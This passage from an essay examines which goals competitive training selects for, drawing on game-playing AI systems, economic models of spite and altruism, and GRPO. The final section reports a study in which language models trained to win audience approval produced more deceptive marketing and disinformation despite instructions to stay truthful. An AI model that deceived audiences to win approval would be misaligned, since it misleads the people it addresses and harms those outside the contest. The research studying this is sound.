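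Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports on a public challenge in which the program started without its queen and its human opponent without a knight. It scored over 86% in its first 300 or so fast games, mostly against international masters. Most later games were slightly slower, and at that speed only one player, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead of it. Leela often played for blocked positions where its opponent couldn't easily make progress without giving material back. It also generally allowed a draw by repetition while it was still far behind. Allowing those draws fits a program that pursues expected reward, whereas one whose only goal was to beat its opponent would have played on.

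### Reading OpenAI Five's expectations

Leela's users tell it what to assume about its opponents, but OpenAI Five had to learn what to expect. Its network has a memory that carries information from one moment to the next. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small separate networks, which they call decoders, to predict events from this memory. The events included the agent's team destroying a tower and the enemy destroying one of the team's buildings. The target for each prediction was 1 just before the event and lower the further away the event was, about 0.6 a minute beforehand.

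The decoders could often predict such events 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In 1,000 self-play games, they predicted the objectives of the agent's own team best from the memory of version 10,000, but their predictions of enemy objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. OpenAI Five's memory thus came to hold more information relevant to what the enemy would do, although its reward never depended on predicting anything.

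This is weaker evidence of an opponent model than it first appears. In self-play the enemy is a copy of the agent, so a network that encodes what it would do in the enemy's position already encodes a good deal about the enemy. The decoders also had several layers, unlike the linear probes used on AlphaZero, so they could have computed some forecasts themselves from the current game state. Raiman and colleagues didn't alter the decoded information to see whether the agent's actions changed, so we don't know how much OpenAI Five relied on it.

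In a game against the world champions, a decoder predicted that OpenAI Five would attack a tower in the enemy base. When an enemy hero came to defend the tower, the decoder stopped predicting the attack. OpenAI Five seems to have adjusted its plans to the enemy's movements, as it would if it used information about the enemy as a means to winning.

OpenAI Five may not have needed to know much about a particular opponent to beat it. It had trained only against versions of itself. Berner and colleagues opened it to the public for four days to see whether unusual play could exploit it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting those that its opponents abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, for a total of 42 losses.

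### Language models that work out who they are playing

Recent experiments show that language models can know about an opponent without playing well against it, and the reverse. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play several games, including repeated two-choice games against an opponent with fixed probabilities. Linear probes could read the opponent's strategy from a model's internal activity more accurately than the model reported it when asked. Choosing the best action given the decoded information would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. Pushing the activity towards a different belief changed the models' actions only weakly.

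These models contained useful information about their opponents but made little use of it. For a fixed strategy, the information may also have been fairly basic. A simple predictor working directly from the move history did almost as well as the probe, since the strategy is close to a count of the opponent's past choices.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found the opposite combination in repeated matching pennies, where the "seeker" wants the two players' choices to match. As seeker, a small language model originally lost an average of 13.5 points per 50-round game against a program that models how another player learns. After training on actions chosen in past games, it won an average of 2.3. A version trained to write out its prediction before acting also improved, but its forecasts of the opponent's choices were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. Good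 results against an opponent therefore don't show that an agent has an accurate model of it.

Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a more capable model. When the simulator told it what the opponent actually believed GPT-5.4 would do next, it chose the best action 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. Asking GPT-5.4 to infer and report the opponent's belief on its own didn't reliably improve its forecasts. The test with supplied beliefs covered only 54 decisions. Sobotka and colleagues also found that writing decoded beliefs into the prompt didn't consistently raise their models' payoffs.

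Some systems make the opponent model an explicit step. *SOM* (2026) has a language model first build a structured account of how the opponent makes decisions and then predict from it. *SAGE* (2026) assigns probabilities to several types of opponent in Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. In one example, the prize was worth 1 and the equilibrium strategy would bid 1 in 91% of cases. The system assigned a 99.9% probability to an opponent that always bid the value of the prize, so it bid 2 and won. Here the designers set the opponent model's purpose, and the agent used the model to choose a bid.

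### Self-play against fixed opponents

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained by self-play with models trained against a fixed opponent. In the self-play method, one model plays both seats in noughts and crosses, in Kuhn Poker (a poker game with three cards) and in a trading game called Simple Negotiation. In each seat, it gets +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The algorithm keeps a separate baseline for each seat in each game, so it doesn't credit the model's moves for an advantage that came from going first. Without these baselines, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning.

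To compare training opponents, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on Kuhn Poker alone and tested it on eight sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Self-play | 43.4 |
| Against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
| Against Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6 |
| Imitating a larger model's games | 37.4 |

The win rate of the model trained against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384 in games against Gemini. The self-play model won between 50% and 52% of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret this contrast as exploitation of a fixed opponent by the first model and continued learning by the second. The win rates alone are not enough to support that interpretation, because a model that was getting better at poker in general would also win more often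 against Gemini, and a self-play model will usually win about half its games against a recent copy whether or not it is improving. The reasoning scores are better evidence that training against Gemini taught the model something narrower.

Training by self-play on all three games also helped with games that the model hadn't seen. Its win rates against Gemini-2.0-Flash were:

| Unseen game | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | After self-play |
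|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Pig Dice | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Much of the improvement may come from learning to follow the rules and answer properly, since ordinary instruction tuning produced most of the same improvement. Harder versions of the training games are more informative. In Kuhn Poker with five cards instead of three, the self-play model won 50.1% of its games, compared with 28.6% for the model trained to imitate expert games and 21.9% for the base model.

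Some of the model's written reasoning was about its opponent. In one poker game, it noted that the other player had held a king twice and won, guessed that this player had strong cards or bluffed a lot, and considered betting with a jack, the lowest card. This reasoning is poor, because past deals don't predict the next card and betting with the lowest card works only if the opponent folds. But the model considered the opponent's habits in order to choose a bet, which is the ordinary use of an opponent model as a means.

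Better transfer shows that self-play taught the model more general skills, but doesn't show that it gave the model a different goal. Working through cases and calculating expected values would help a model whether its goal was to win, to get reward or to make its opponent lose. The model trained against Gemini may have had the same goal as the self-play model and learned a narrower way to achieve it. The reasoning tests don't help distinguish these goals either, because a mathematics problem has no opponent.

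Simple Negotiation comes closer to a useful test. The two players value resources differently, so a trade can make both better off, but the reward for the game is zero-sum. If the player with the larger gain wins, accepting a trade worth 5 points to the model and 8 to its partner could make the model lose. Researchers could tell the trained model that each player will now keep its gains and that there will be no winner, check that it understands, and offer the same trade. A model trying to maximize its own gain would accept. If the model refused, it would be giving up 5 points to keep its partner from gaining 8.

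## Which goals competition selects for

Economists and biologists have long studied a question much like the one about self-play. Economists ask whether competition for profit favors firms that aim at profit, and biologists ask whether competition to leave offspring favors animals that aim at offspring.

Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that firms which fail to maximise profit lose out to more profitable rivals, so the survivors act as profit-maximisers even if none of them is aiming for profit. This is convincing when a firm's profit depends only on its own decisions. But when rivals adjust to the kind of firm they face, a firm can sometimes earn more profit by pursuing a goal other than profit.

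### Two sellers

Economists study this with the *indirect evolutionary approach*. Each agent chooses actions that serve its own goal, but selection depends only on the real payoffs from those actions. Goals that bring higher payoffs become more common through inheritance or imitation. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) contrasts this approach with standard evolutionary game theory, where each individual is programmed with a strategy.

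Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. If they make $q_1$ and $q_2$ units, the price is $12-q_1-q_2$. Seller 1's profit is

$$\pi_1=q_1(12-q_1-q_2)$$

and the output that maximises it is $(12-q_2)/2$. If both sellers maximise profit, each makes 4 units. The price is then 4, and each earns 16.

Now suppose seller 1 wants to maximise its profit lead over seller 2, which is $(q_1-q_2)(12-q_1-q_2)$. This is highest at $q_1=6$, whatever seller 2 does. If seller 2 knows this and maximises its own profit, it makes 3 units. The price is then 3, so seller 1 earns 18 and seller 2 earns 9. Seller 1 earns more than a profit-maximiser would in its place.

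When two lead-maximisers meet, each makes 6 units, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything:

| Seller's goal | Profit against a profit-maximiser | Profit against a lead-maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 16 | 9 |
| Lead | 18 | 0 |

In a large population of these two types, where sellers meet at random and know each other's goals, lead-maximisers would spread while they were rare. They would stop spreading once they made up 2/11 of the population (about 18%), where both types average 14.7.

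Milder versions of the goal can also compete. Suppose a seller maximises its own profit minus some fraction of its rival's. Alex Possajennikov found the stable fraction for a family of games that includes this one, where it is one third. Two such sellers each make 4.5 units and earn 13.5. Selection based only on profit therefore produces sellers who earn less than they would if both cared only about their own profit.

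### Why a slight distortion pays

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, showed that this happens in nearly every game of a broad class. Let $\tau$ measure how far seller 1's goal departs from profit, with $\tau=0$ meaning that it wants profit alone. If both sellers play a Nash equilibrium given their goals, a slight distortion changes seller 1's real profit at the rate

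$$\frac{d\pi_1}{d\tau}=\frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial q_1}\frac{dq_1}{d\tau}+\frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial q_2}\frac{dq_2}{d\tau}$$

The first term is the effect of the change in seller 1's own output. An undistorted seller has already chosen the output that maximises its profit, so $\partial\pi_1/\partial q_1$ is zero and a small move away from that output barely changes its profit. The second term is the effect of the rival's reaction, which generally isn't zero. A slight distortion in one direction or the other therefore raises real profit.

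For example, suppose seller 1 maximizes its own profit minus a tenth of its rival's. It then makes 4.26 units instead of 4. If the rival kept making 4, seller 1's profit would fall by about 0.07. But the rival cuts its output to 3.87, which adds 0.55 to seller 1's profit, so that profit rises to 16.48.

Heifetz and colleagues conclude that selection won't settle on a population whose members want only their real payoffs. Their proof requires actions that vary continuously and an equilibrium away from the edges of the range of possible actions. If the equilibrium is at an edge, a slight distortion in what a player wants may not change anyone's behaviour, so it may neither help nor hurt that player.

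Which distortion helps a player depends on the game. As Alger explains, spite does well when more effort by one side makes effort less worthwhile for the other, as with the two sellers or two boats fishing the same lake. A spiteful player is committed to taking more, so its rival takes less. Altruism does well when more effort by one side makes effort more worthwhile for the other. Suppose a team member who puts in effort $x$ while its partner puts in $y$ earns $x(12+y/2)-x^2$. Two members who want only their own payoffs each put in 8 and earn 64. The stable goal gives the partner's payoff a third of the weight of one's own, and two members with that goal each put in 9 and earn 67.5.

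A distortion can be a false belief rather than a goal. Heifetz and colleagues consider players who overestimate the return on their own actions. Similarly, a seller who wants profit but wrongly believes that the price is $13-q_1-q_2$ makes 4.67 units and earns 17.1, because its rival cuts output to 3.67. Selection favours this seller for the same reason that it favours a spiteful one, so a seller's success doesn't show whether it is mistaken or spiteful. The dispute over KataGo is likewise about whether it misjudges its rings of stones or wants something other than winning.

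### When rivals can't see the goal

If the rival doesn't know that it is facing a lead-maximiser, it will make 4 units as usual. The lead-maximiser still makes 6, so the price falls to 2 and the distortion only lowers the lead-maximiser's profit, from 16 to 12.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found in *Evolution of Preferences* that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the real payoffs. Alger reports that agents who want their own payoff prevail when goals are hidden and opponents meet at random. But we can't infer an agent's goal from a stable outcome, because in this market a seller that wants profit and a seller that only wants to produce 4 units would produce the same output.

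Dekel and colleagues found that when players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. The spiteful sellers' outcome is inefficient, since they earn 13.5 each but could earn 18 if each made 3 units. The two results are consistent because Dekel and colleagues let any preferences compete, while the spite result allows only goals that add or subtract some multiple of the rival's profit.

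One of those preferences is complete indifference. An indifferent seller has no reason to deviate from any plan, so it could make 4 units when it meets a profit-maximiser and 3 when it meets another of its kind. It would earn 16 in the first case and 18 in the second, and so spread through a population of profit-maximisers. Biologists and economists call this the "secret handshake". (The theorem covers games with finitely many actions, so strictly the sellers would have to choose from a list of outputs.) Predicting which goals will evolve therefore requires knowing which goals can arise, and nobody has a list of those for neural networks.

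Partial visibility lies between these cases. Heifetz and colleagues show that distortions survive in an example where players observe each other's preferences with some noise. Dekel and colleagues found that most of their results for unrandomised play hold when preferences are almost hidden, but that an inefficient equilibrium may become unstable if there is even a tiny chance of seeing the opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, replies that this depends on the rare signal being fully revealing. If the signal is almost uninformative, every equilibrium in which each player would lose by deviating remains stable, however often the signal arrives.

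Rivals may not need to see a goal to react to it. Heifetz and colleagues point out that in many games, players who know very little can reach an equilibrium by adapting over several rounds. A profit-maximiser that repeatedly meets the same lead-maximiser will see its rival make 6 units every time and learn to make 3, without learning why the rival makes so many. Agents that train against each other can adapt in the same way even if they have no concept of a goal.

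### Two-player zero-sum games

The benefit of a distorted goal disappears in a two-player zero-sum game. The rival's payoff is $-\pi_1$, so

$$\frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial q_2}=-\frac{\partial \pi_2}{\partial q_2}$$

where $q_2$ now stands for the rival's action. At an equilibrium like the one in the sellers' example, an undistorted rival has already chosen the action that maximises its own payoff, so the right-hand side is zero. Both terms in the formula for $d\pi_1/d\tau$ then vanish.

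A more general argument needs no calculus. If the rival responds as well as possible, an agent gets its policy's worst-case payoff, which can't exceed the minimax value. An agent that wants its real payoff already gets that value at equilibrium, so it can't do better with a distorted goal. As shown earlier, spite doesn't change how an agent plays such a game.

Selection doesn't necessarily remove a distortion that has lost its advantage. Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 and a loss −1. One player enjoys throwing rock, which is worth an extra 0.3 to it each time, and its opponent wants only to win. At equilibrium the opponent throws paper 43% of the time, rock 33% and scissors 23%, which makes the rock-lover indifferent among its throws. The rock-lover must still throw each a third of the time, because otherwise the opponent would gain by changing its mix. Not counting the bonus,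 the rock-lover averages 0, as a player who didn't enjoy rock would, so selection by payoff doesn't favor either.

The argument assumes that the rival cares only about winning. If the rival also likes playing rock for its own sake, the game is no longer zero-sum in terms of what the two players value, and a commitment might change the rival's behaviour to the agent's advantage. Adding a third player could have the same effect, because hurting one opponent may then help the other opponent instead of the agent.

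### Harming rivals in a small population

The hidden lead-maximiser earned only 12, but it reduced its rival's profit to 8. If these are the only two sellers, anyone who copies the higher earner will copy the lead-maximiser. In a large population, it lowers the profit of only one profit-maximiser among many. The rest still earn 16, so the lead-maximiser falls behind.

The economist Mark Schaffer worked out in the late 1980s how this depends on the size of the population. Suppose $N$ agents meet in random pairs, and all but one follow the same policy $x$. The exception follows policy $y$. Writing $\pi(y,x)$ for the payoff of $y$ against $x$, the exception's advantage over the average of the others is

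$$\pi(y,x)-\frac{1}{N-1}\,\pi(x,y)-\frac{N-2}{N-1}\,\pi(x,x)$$

An agent following $x$ has a $1/(N-1)$ chance of meeting the exception, which explains the middle term. The last term doesn't depend on $y$. The most successful exception therefore maximises its own payoff minus $1/(N-1)$ of its opponent's. With two agents, this is its lead over its opponent. With four, the weight on the opponent's payoff is a third, and with 101 it is 1%.

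Suppose four sellers compete in pairs, and one makes 4.5 units while the others make 4. That seller earns 15.75, less than the 16 it would have earned by making 4. But its opponent earns 14 and the other two earn 16 each, so the other three average 15.33, below its 15.75. Harming others can therefore spread in a small population even when it lowers one's own earnings and nobody observes or reacts to anybody's goal.

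*Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* (Lehmann, Alger and Weibull, 2015) models a population divided into small local groups, where offspring compete for places left by adults that die. When selection is weak, individuals behave as if they cared about their own payoff, the payoff the group would get if everyone acted as they do, and how far ahead of their neighbours they are. Without the assumption of weak selection, no simple goal fits their behaviour in general.

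### What an evolved agent can be said to maximise

In *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, Okasha and Martens (2016) propose a test for claims of this kind. The test is to choose a possible goal, work out how two rational players with that goal would behave, and check whether natural selection produces the same behaviour.

They apply the test to a game in which altruists give up $c$ of their own payoff to raise their partners' payoffs by $b$, and selfish players do nothing. Relatedness, $r$, is the probability that an altruist's partner is an altruist minus the probability that a selfish player's partner is. Altruism spreads if $rb>c$. Maximising one's own payoff fails the test, because rational players with that goal would never help. Maximising one's own payoff plus $r$ times one's partner's payoff passes.

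But this second goal can fail if two altruists together produce an extra benefit $d$ for each. Take $b=3$, $c=2$, $r=0.5$ and $d=0.4$. Selection then eliminates altruism, whatever share of the population it starts with. Yet two players who care about their partner's payoff half as much as their own could remain altruists, since each scores 2.1 by helping and only 2 by switching to selfishness. A different goal passes the test in both versions of the game:

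$$U(i,j)=r\,V(i,i)+(1-r)\,V(i,j)$$

where $V(i,j)$ is a player's real payoff from choosing $i$ when its partner chooses $j$. Such a player acts as if its partner might copy its choice. In the example, it scores 1.4 by helping an altruist and 1.5 by switching, so it switches.

Okasha and Martens require the goal to stay fixed as the population changes. Otherwise one could explain any behaviour by changing the goal to match. Their requirement would rule out describing a rock-paper-scissors agent in self-play as wanting to throw paper at one stage of training and scissors at the next.

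If a fixed goal passes the test, other goals pass it too. Adding an amount to the player's payoff that depends only on the opponent's choice leaves the equilibria unchanged, because the player can't affect that amount. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent loses 5 points of satisfaction whenever its opponent throws rock. It would play exactly as an ordinary agent would, and would behave differently only if it could choose its opponents, because it would avoid those who often throw rock.

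### Goals and fixed rules

A lead-maximising seller always makes 6 units, so a machine hard-coded to make 6 would do just as well in this market. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton let fixed rules like this compete with agents that work out their best action from a goal. In a single game, if working out the best action carries any penalty, the only stable strategy is the fixed rule that plays the Nash equilibrium of the real payoffs, which for the sellers means making 4 units.

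If a population of sellers starts with the stable degree of spite, a fixed rule of making 4.5 units earns the same 13.5 without the effort of calculating, so it spreads. But sellers with fixed rules don't react to their rivals. Once they are common, trying to make a rival retreat is pointless, and a seller can do better by making 3.75 units and earning 14.1. Some seller can always gain by changing output unless everyone makes 4 units.

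The result can reverse when agents play several games. A fixed rule may need a separate number for each game, while one goal covers them all. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents playing two games with different effects on the other player. When each extra number carried a large enough penalty, the populations nearly always settled on agents with goals. If a game that strongly harmed or benefited the other player came up often enough, those goals included spite or altruism. When 90% of the games were harmful ones, the agents ended up with nearly the lowest combined payoffs in the experiment.

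These results required a penalty per number 100 to 200 times the penalty for rational choice. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that this may look unrealistic, but argue that learning and recognising each new situation could be much more demanding than having a general procedure for choosing.

Their argument resembles Mallen's case for reward-seeking, in which a single goal has the advantage of applying in every context. But a goal that includes some spite can apply just as widely as maximising one's own payoff. Breadth favours a general goal over many separate habits, but that goal need not be the payoff used for selection.

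### Which of these conditions self-play meets

Neural networks trained by gradient updates differ from the populations in these models, so the conclusions below are inferences. They depend on whether opponents react to the agent, whether the game is zero-sum, and whether training compares a small number of agents with one another.

Chess and Go are zero-sum, so an agent in ordinary self-play gains no advantage by making its opponent react to a distorted goal. Ordinary self-play also has only one current network, so there is no small pool of rivals to outlast. The economic models therefore give no reason to expect chess training to produce spite or to remove a harmless extra preference. League training, as in AlphaStar, adds opponents that learn to counter the main agents, but each match remains zero-sum.

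Self-play in other games is different in principle, though ordinary updates still don't account for the benefit of changing a rival's behaviour. Two copies of a seller trained this way would each approach an output of 4 units, because each update treats the other copy's output as fixed. A distorted goal could help only when training can reward an agent for influencing its opponents' behaviour, for example when opponents react within an episode.

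The Capture the Flag agents come closest to the economists' set-up, because they learned from internal rewards but were selected for winning. Internal rewards that differed from winning could help even though the game was zero-sum, because they gave the agents more to learn from. The economic models leave out this benefit because their agents already know how to pursue their goals.

Small groups appear in GRPO, the language-model training method that compares each attempt with its group's average. In a group of $N$ attempts with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$, attempt $i$ scores

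$$R_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_j R_j=\frac{N-1}{N}\left(R_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\right)$$

The weight on each of the other attempts is $1/(N-1)$, the same as in Schaffer's result. In a group of four, an attempt gains a third as much from reducing another's reward by 1 as from raising its own by 1. This pressure usually has no effect because separate attempts can't affect one another, but it would matter if they shared files or a workspace.

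Language-model agents that trade or negotiate may meet more of the conditions, because both sides can gain and each can read what the other writes and adjust to it. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning agents trained together may develop concern for other agents' payoffs, positive or negative, to the extent that their training resembles the model. They note that training often penalises complex policies and that neural networks may favour simple functions even without a penalty. They didn't test their suggestion on trained networks.

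### Language models competing for an audience

Batu El and James Zou tested what competition does to language models' behaviour in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). Their models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, which chose between competing versions. Training then made the models more like the versions that the audiences preferred. El and Zou measured how the models' success changed, along with the amount of misleading or harmful content:

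| Setting | Gain in success | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These changes appeared even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Competition for approval can therefore favour deception when deception wins approval. It then harms people outside the contest, whereas competition between the two sellers benefits buyers by lowering the price.

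The experiment doesn't show that the models came to want sales, votes or their rivals' defeat. A model could invent a product feature because it had learned to try to get the audience to choose it, or because pitches with invented features were common among the winning examples. Either would produce the same misleading pitch. Researchers could distinguish these causes by telling a trained model that its next audience checks every claim and rejects inaccurate pitches. If it understood this, a model that wanted to win would stop inventing features, while one that had only picked up a habit might continue.
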